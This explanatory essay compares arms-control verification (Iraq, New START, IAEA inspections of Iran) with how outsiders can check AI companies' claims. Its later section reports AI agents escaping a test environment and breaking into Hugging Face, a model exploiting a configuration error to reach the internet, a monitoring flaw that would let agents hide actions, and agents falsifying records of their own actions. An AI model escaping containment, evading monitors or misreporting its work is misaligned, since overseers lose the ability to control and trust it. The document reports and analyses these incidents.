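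The Silberman-Robb Commission, an official inquiry into the intelligence failure, reported in 2005 that investigators had found no mobile biological weapons factories in Iraq after the invasion. In 2011 Curveball told The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein.

### Weapons that Iraq destroyed without inspectors

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to give them up under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, with no inspectors present and few usable records. In 1992 it admitted destroying missiles and chemical munitions, but it did not admit having made biological weapons until 1995.

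From then on Iraq could not prove its claim, even though it was true. In 2003 the chief United Nations inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but had given no convincing evidence of the destruction. Inspectors therefore had no reliable figure for how much Iraq had made or how much it had destroyed. American intelligence agencies treated this gap in the accounting as one sign that Iraq still had biological weapons.

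Missing records of destruction are much weaker evidence of hidden weapons than they look. Suppose a government that had secretly destroyed its weapons would be unable to document this 80% of the time, and one that had kept them would lack such documents 95% of the time. Missing documents are then only about 1.2 times as likely if the weapons are hidden, and raise the probability of hidden weapons from 0.5 to 0.54. Iraq's earlier lies were a better reason for suspicion, because it had concealed a whole programme until 1995 and could have been concealing what was left of it.

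Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. After defecting to Jordan in August 1995, he told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons. This claim went against his own interest, since he wanted the regime gone. But he had only recently left that regime, and inspectors were just then discovering how much it had hidden from them, so they had reason to want evidence beyond his word.

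Physical evidence could confirm some of what witnesses claimed. In early 2003 Iraqis dug up a site where they said they had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents, and inspectors accounted for most of them from the fragments. Metal casings survive in the ground and can be counted. Anthrax poured into a pit is harder to verify, because soil samples may show that it was there but can hardly show how many litres there were.

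The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons soon afterwards. Iraq could have avoided much of the later dispute by destroying them in front of inspectors. Between 1992 and 1994, United Nations teams counted and then destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions that Iraq had declared and handed over, so nobody had to rely on Iraq's word that those were gone.

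## Inspections, satellites and data exchange in arms control

Iraq destroyed its weapons first and tried to prove it afterwards. The United States and Russia instead agreed in advance, under the New START treaty, what each would tell the other about its long-range nuclear weapons and how the other could check it. The treaty took effect in February 2011.

### Following one missile through New START

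The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit, of 800, covered deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve it could quickly deploy.

Under New START, each government declared the numbers, types and locations of its treaty-limited items in a database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The two governments updated the data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. They had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications by some point in 2012, according to a State Department briefing, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Each side could carry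 out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. According to the State Department, ten of these were for sites with deployed weapons and eight for sites with only non-deployed ones. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

The database by itself was a report from an interested party. But to hide something about one new missile, a government would have had to make its false entry match the notifications, the identifiers, the satellite images and whatever the inspectors found. Russia's mobile missiles, for example, came from a plant at Votkinsk, which American monitors had watched continuously under START, the earlier treaty. New START replaced the monitors with a rule that Russia must give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that this gave the United States time to point its satellites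 at the plant.

| False or missing entry | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| The missile leaves the plant without notice | A satellite photographs a departure that matches no notification |
| The government announces the missile but leaves it out of the database | The notifications add up to one more missile than the database |
| The database puts the missile in storage, but it is on a launcher | Inspectors can't find it in the store, or read its identifier at the missile base |
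| The database gives the missile one warhead, but it carries three | Inspectors choose that missile and count |

Some mismatches would be clerical errors, and the treaty set up a joint commission where the two sides could resolve them. But a side that cheated would have to keep every record consistent for as long as the missile existed.

Inspectors checked warhead counts by sampling missiles. Suppose a base declares ten missiles with one warhead each, but two of them carry three. Inspectors who pick one missile at random per visit have a 20% chance of finding a false entry on one visit and a 67% chance over five. A base had to declare its figures before inspectors chose a missile, so its commander could not correct only the entry they were about to check.

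These checks could still miss a missile that had never been recorded. The two countries had exchanged similar data under START since the 1990s, so they began New START with a much better baseline than the UN had for Rwanda's army. The treaty did not limit non-deployed missiles, but it required each side to label them and keep them at specified places away from deployment sites. The Arms Control Association says the labels were meant to reduce concern about hidden stocks.

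### Since the treaty expired

The treaty's checks stopped well before the treaty itself ended. The two governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. The United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and telemetry (the technical measurements a missile transmits in a test flight) and suspending inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits, but the United States could now check this only through satellites and other intelligence.

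New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. In October the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that since the expiry the two countries had had no arms-control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new treaty. The deal may therefore never have existed. Even if it did, it would have been almost impossible to verify, because the two sides had not agreed what "drastic" meant.

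Kommersant adds that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a while, but the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was building up its own. A few Cold War agreements remain in force, such as a 1971 accord on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but none of them limits arsenals. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000, as Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* points out.

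The United States and Russia can still monitor each other, but they no longer have any limits on strategic nuclear weapons to verify. Their commitment under New START not to interfere with each other's satellites has also lapsed.

### What a satellite can see

Satellites are good at finding large objects outdoors, such as missile silos, submarines in port, launch vehicles leaving a garrison and buildings under construction. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used commercial satellite images to establish that the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. It later confirmed a report from an interested party when an image showed severe damage at a heavy-water plant that Iran had said was attacked two days earlier.

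A nuclear warhead is small enough to fit in a van, and armies usually store warheads in bunkers. A satellite image can show how many bunkers there are and how well guarded they look, but not how many warheads, if any, are inside. It also can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, which is why New START's inspectors had to count them on site. Software doesn't appear in images either, whether it guides a missile or runs in a data centre. A column of launchers leaving its garrison for an exercise may look just like one preparing for war.

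The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that satellites and similar means supply much information about Russia's forces, but argues that the treaty's data and notifications added context that no other source could. An analyst who sees a truck at a missile plant can learn from a notification what it is supposed to be carrying, then check where the load turns up next.

Analysts looking at Iran have no such information. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Iran may have been moving the uranium, but it may only have been clearing rubble or guarding the entrance, so the traffic is weak evidence that any uranium had left. The agency also saw activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement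 with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that without access the agency could not confirm "the nature and purpose of the activities".

### Iran without inspectors

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declarations. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect within a month if enough for a bomb has gone missing. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

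The agency did have a good baseline. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. By the agency's usual measure, the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Since then the agency has lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is, maintained by seals, cameras and visits. If inspectors returned now and found 400 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the other 40.9 kilograms was under rubble, destroyed or in a secret plant. Iran's records might help, but inspectors would have to check them despite a gap of well over a year in their own.

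By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every declared facility that the bombing had missed, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. They could therefore say that, as of late December, Iran was not separating plutonium at two facilities in Tehran. The second war began on 28 February, and verification stopped again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, did not repeat that assurance. By then inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, so the agency could not say whether Iran was separating plutonium in Tehran.

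The enrichment plant at Isfahan is harder to verify because inspectors have never been inside it. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. On 13 November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since February 2021 the IAEA has also had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it can't say how many Iran could have put in a secret plant.

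The remaining evidence is mostly second-hand. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile was still where it had been before the first war, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In October he said there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Satellite images could support that statement fairly well for buildings above ground, but much less well for work inside tunnels.

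In November, the agency found that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". It could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium, but it did not accuse Iran of doing so. The agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran replied that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United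 States bombed the sites itself, which weakens its standing to accuse Iran, but nobody disputes that Iran is refusing access.

### How much inspection it takes to deter

Ikle's argument that detection deters only a violator who fears the consequences can be put in numbers. Suppose a state gains *g* if it breaks a promise and inspectors miss it, and loses *b* if they catch it. Keeping the promise is worth zero. Inspectors visit a share *q* of the sites, and if they visit the right one they detect the violation with probability *d*. The chance of being caught is then *qd*, and on average the violation is worth

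(1 − *qd*) × *g* − *qd* × *b*.

The violation has no expected benefit if this is zero or less, which requires *qd* to be at least *g*/(*g* + *b*). Suppose the gain is 4 and inspectors detect a violation in 80% of visits to the right site.

| Loss if caught (*b*) | Chance of being caught needed to deter | Share of sites to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 89% | No share is enough |

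The last row describes a powerful actor that others find hard to punish. Even inspectors who visit every site catch only 80% of violations, so the actor still expects to gain by cheating. An army that expects no more than a critical resolution has little reason to leave the quarry outside Tolvar, however many inspectors come. Better instruments would help if they raised *d* above 89%, but inspectors would still have to visit nearly every site. It may be easier to make the consequences of exposure more severe.

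The loss also has to depend on being caught. If a government expects sanctions or bombs whether or not it complies, it loses little more by cheating, and *b* is close to zero even if the punishment is severe. Iran may now see its position this way. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and the United States and Israel have bombed its nuclear sites in two wars. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (*IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Russia can veto any new measure in the Council, and Iran's ambassador had just told the board that Iran associated itself with a joint statement delivered by Russia (Najafi, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

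New START had a similar weakness. When Russia suspended the treaty, the United States responded mainly by withholding what Russia was withholding. This hurt Russia only to the extent that it valued the American data.

The calculation also takes the inspection rate as given, but inspections cost money, and a government that trusts the other side may be tempted to skip them. If the other side notices, cheating becomes more attractive. A fixed yearly quota helps if both sides use it even in quiet years. In 2011, New START's first year, the United States and Russia each carried out all 18 inspections the treaty allowed.

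### Why an honest state might refuse

Even states with nothing to hide often don't welcome inspections, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors have to see enough of a state's forces to show a rival that it is complying, but what they see may also reveal where those forces are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can show compliance without revealing enough to help the rival defeat those forces. For many weapons there may be no such level, and then the two sides keep arming even though both would be better off with limits.

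Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries, which makes the cases important. But there are only three, and a government's stated reasons are hard to use as evidence because a state that plans to cheat will also say it is protecting military secrets.

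Iran's refusal to let inspectors into Isfahan is weak evidence that it has moved any uranium, because it would have a reason to refuse even if it had not. If inspectors confirmed that the uranium was in a particular tunnel, governments that have already bombed Isfahan would probably find out. The IAEA's November report was confidential, but Reuters and AFP had both seen it on the day it came out. Iran would also have a reason to let inspectors in, since its enemies already know where the tunnels are and may grow more afraid that Iran is building a bomb the longer nobody checks them.

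The theory also helps explain what New START covered. Satellites had already located the silos, so inspecting them revealed little more. Mobile missiles and submarines survive by being hard to find, and the treaty let inspectors examine them at their bases without following them on patrol. It also required telemetry on no more than five test launches a year, whereas START had relied on telemetry heavily. These choices reduced what each side learned about the other but still let it check the limits both had accepted.

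### Managed access

Negotiators have tried to make more inspections acceptable through managed access, which lets inspectors in but allows the host to hide things unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a short-notice "challenge" inspection may cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it denies them access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against a determined cheat.

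Under New START, Russian and American crews routinely covered the warheads before inspectors arrived, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. If the host said a covered object was not nuclear, inspectors could test this with a neutron detector.

Engineers have tried to go further with information barriers, devices that measure a warhead in detail but show the inspector only a green or red light. Britain and Norway built a prototype in a joint project that began in 2007. Both sides have to trust the same device, but the host worries that it is secretly storing the measurements, and the inspector worries that somebody has rigged it to show green.

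The IAEA's own rules for managed access can protect commercial secrets and sensitive technology. They are part of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Iran signed it in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021. The managed-access rules would help Iran less at Isfahan, because inspectors need to establish whether the uranium is there and Iran may be trying to conceal its presence.

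Managed access also gives a cheating state more places to hide things. Suppose the covers and closed rooms lower the chance of detection from 80% to 60%. To deter a state that would lose 6 if caught, inspectors must now visit two-thirds of the sites instead of half. If the state would lose only 1, inspecting every site is just enough to deter it at 80% but not at 60%.

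## Statements, insiders and invited evaluators as evidence about AI companies

Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to admit the IAEA's inspectors, though it is now refusing them. No comparable agreement lets anyone into an AI company to check whether it has stopped training a model. Outsiders have to rely on what the company announces, what its employees tell reporters, and what evaluators invited by the company can publish. All three kinds of evidence appeared in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each said it had paused some of its work.

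### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

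OpenAI's two-week pause applied to only one kind of training, and only to models meant for release. Smaller training runs continued so that OpenAI could study how its models behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Fortune's headline left out the pause's limits and described it only as a two-week pause in AI training.

OpenAI described that pause in the past tense and gave no dates, so no outsider could have checked it while it lasted. An outsider could in principle have checked the hold on the largest run, but only if they knew when OpenAI had meant to start it, because a run always planned for late August would look the same as a delayed one. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the hold ended on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

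The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and had made this public by 25 September. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it did not announce the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For three weeks, anyone relying on the September announcement would have wrongly believed that training was still paused. OpenAI could have prevented this by promising to announce any restart on the day it happened.

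OpenAI said it was resuming after setting teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents had found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet, and the company said it had fixed them. Its admission that the flaws existed is fairly credible because it hurts the company. Its reassurance needs more careful reading, because OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The word "trivially" limits this finding much as "visible" limited the UN team's finding about Syrian intelligence agents in Lebanon.

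OpenAI designed this test, ran it and judged the result a pass. An outsider would have had trouble naming a better standard. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when it may start again. A company therefore breaks no rule by resuming after 11 days, or even after an hour.

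### A pause and a withdrawal at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its own pause on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic itself decided which environments were higher-risk. Without a list of all the environments it was using, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had paused most of its reinforcement learning or a small part of it.

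A withdrawal earlier that summer was much easier to confirm. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Customers who tried to use the models could see that they were gone and, later, that they were back, just as the residents of Uvira noticed police standing where soldiers had stood the day before. Customers could not see whether anyone inside Anthropic was still running the models.

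A training pause has no such witnesses. There are still fairly good reasons to believe that both companies paused roughly what they said they had, because a false announcement would have carried some risk. Many employees would have noticed if work on this scale hadn't stopped. Since January 2026, California law has also prohibited large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks, though lawyers could dispute whether that rule covers a particular pause.

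The companies also stood to gain from announcing a pause, because it makes a company look responsible and suggests that its next product is very powerful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to build tools for coordinating this sort of pacing between companies and countries. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would need to know how much OpenAI had actually stopped, and neither announcement gave enough detail to show this.

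### When employees would talk

If OpenAI had secretly kept training in September, its own researchers would have been the first to know. Suppose 500 employees would notice a run that was supposed to have stopped, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of telling a reporter. The chance that at least one talks is then about 63%. If nobody would invent such a story, the absence of a leak favours the company's claim by a ratio of about 2.7, and raises the editor's probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.73. If just 20 employees would notice, the probability rises only to 0.51.

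Potential leakers are therefore a better check on a large training run than on a few executives' budget decision, although the best-known leak about an AI company's promise did concern a budget.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not kept the promise. About half a dozen unnamed sources told the magazine that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

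Researchers know first-hand when they ask for chips and don't get them, but they are less able to say what share of the company's computing power they received, because that requires knowing the company-wide total. One of the two leaders, Jan Leike, had already written publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. His statement supports the report, but less strongly than an independent source would, because Fortune may have interviewed him or people he had talked to.

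The wording of the promise also made it hard to show that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI had four years to deliver, so it could have given the team very little in the first ten months and still claimed to be on schedule. That defence became much less plausible when OpenAI disbanded the team that May, although it said that other groups would continue the work. If OpenAI had promised a specific number of chips by a specific date, a single employee could have settled whether it had kept the promise.

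The people who spoke to Fortune had good reason to stay anonymous. Until that month, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' vested shares if they criticized the company. It dropped the clauses after Vox reported on them.

The law has since improved somewhat. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It would not protect an engineer who phones the editor to say that a supposedly paused training run is still going.

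The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

Employees will speak openly when it is safe. In July 2026, as Perez notes, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international capacity to pace the automation of AI development. The signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so signing can't have been very risky. Signing the statement doesn't show that the same people would report their own employer for breaking a promise.

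Honest insiders can also misjudge what is going on around them. In informal polls at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, employees estimated that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Outside researchers who studied the company's records estimated that its overall progress had sped up by a factor of about two. They treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The figure of 12 also changed slightly in retelling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives it as the average answer, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives it as the top of the range.

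### Scoring companies on what they publish

Some researchers have tried to judge companies without inside sources. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at eight commitments that 16 companies made from 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and gave each company points for what it had publicly disclosed.

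OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A company that scores zero here may still guard its weights well but not say so, perhaps because describing its security would help a thief. A company could also score well by publishing an excellent policy that it ignores. OpenAI came top of this ranking about two years after making the compute promise that, according to Fortune's sources, it hadn't kept. Both findings can be true, because that promise was not one of the eight and because the score measures disclosure.

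The method is still useful as a first step in checking a promise, because a company that has published nothing about a commitment has given outsiders nothing to test. Wang and colleagues could show which companies had published nothing, across many companies at once, using evidence that any reader can look up. They recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

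### What invited evaluators could see

A company can invite outside evaluators without telling the public everything they find. Most of the invited evaluations in 2026 involved METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It worked on two of them with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

| Evaluation | Access | What could be published |
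|---|---|---|
| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher from each group, accompanied on site, with code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident, published 26 August | Three researchers, six days on site, over 1,000 unredacted transcripts | A detailed report, with a statement on whether important redactions remained |
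| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | Data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviews with staff | Conclusions, with most of the best evidence redacted |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from 15 October | Six METR employees with desks, company equipment and internal tools | METR's findings, with redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |

The Hugging Face investigation shows that invited evaluators can discover things no outside witness could. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, like a victim in Dai's theory of monitoring who can detect a breach but can't tell who is responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, could then read what the agents had written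 while working, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them.

In about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. The terms of the investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not try to confirm it. They took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and they changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

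Investigators of an air crash don't normally need the airline's permission to publish. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry into an AI incident would require investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Only part of this was possible in six days on site, though METR also sees a use for narrower investigations that establish the basic facts quickly.

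The pilot review at OpenAI found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In its statement of 18 August, a week after the review ended, OpenAI had described its expanded monitoring at length without mentioning these flaws. It may not have had the report yet, and it may have been sensible to fix the flaws before disclosing them. But readers of the August statement were judging the pause without knowing about flaws that two outside organizations already knew about.

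The review's rule on redactions was also worse than it looks, because the pilot's terms barred the researchers from telling the editor that anything had been removed. A summary with a serious finding cut out would therefore look the same as a complete one. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a listener can draw conclusions from what an interested party leaves out, provided she knows that something is missing. If METR may say that OpenAI removed a passage, the editor can ask about it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

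### Anthropic's speed, in two versions

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost as much access to a company's systems and records as an employee has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company that day.

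The first detailed results from inside Anthropic came from an assessment that METR had arranged earlier and separately. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

An outsider would have found this hard to establish, because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. A document published with one of its public models had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's comparable figure rose to 1.9 when it included the newer, unreleased models. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress, apart from one jump, had not sped up at all.

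METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, which stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in the private version. Anthropic said there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

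The public sentence was not false, but it left out the doubt, much as "25 trucks went past my shop" became "they have all gone" in Tolvar. The doubt mattered because it concerned a warning level that Anthropic had set for itself. The evaluators agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the assessment team, went further, writing after she read her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy.

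These findings show that a chief executive's public support for restraint is poor evidence that his company is practising it. That does not mean Anthropic broke a promise to slow down, since Amodei had called on the whole industry to do so and the commitment he made for Anthropic was to admit evaluators.

Readers can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of it. METR could state which of its conclusions depended on redacted material, which makes these terms better than those of the pilot at OpenAI. The editor still gets the evidence second-hand, though from a source with better access than any other she has.

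Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help competitors speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Coe and Vaynman described the same difficulty with armies, where inspectors may learn more than they need to verify the limits. McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could also use it.

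OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish their finding that its monitoring had serious flaws. That is stronger evidence that a company will tolerate bad news than Anthropic's decision to let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted the mood of its chief executive's essay. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is moving twice as fast as before, whereas the finding about OpenAI had no such upside.

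### Time, money and friendship

Evaluators who depend on an invitation have little power to insist on better terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate a model called Astra before its release, but got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

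METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses when running their products, and it has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of the companies. Such relationships are hard to avoid in a field with a few dozen organizations, because people who understand these systems have often worked with those who build them. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but this rule doesn't cover friendships.

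Accenture, a consulting firm and Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also has a business arrangement to get companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so it would probably lose by publishing a finding that frightened those customers. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Anthropic did acknowledge that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them.

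*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that no company chooses its own. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic's share of the Accenture investment works out at $200 million a year, so a shortage of money is not the main obstacle. The plan would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies.

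Rotation would also help keep embedded evaluators from growing to like their hosts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it difficult to criticize people who have almost become friends. He also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. It is hard to satisfy both concerns, because evaluators who never socialize with the engineers will hear less from them, and evaluators who leave every year will spend much of their time learning where to look.

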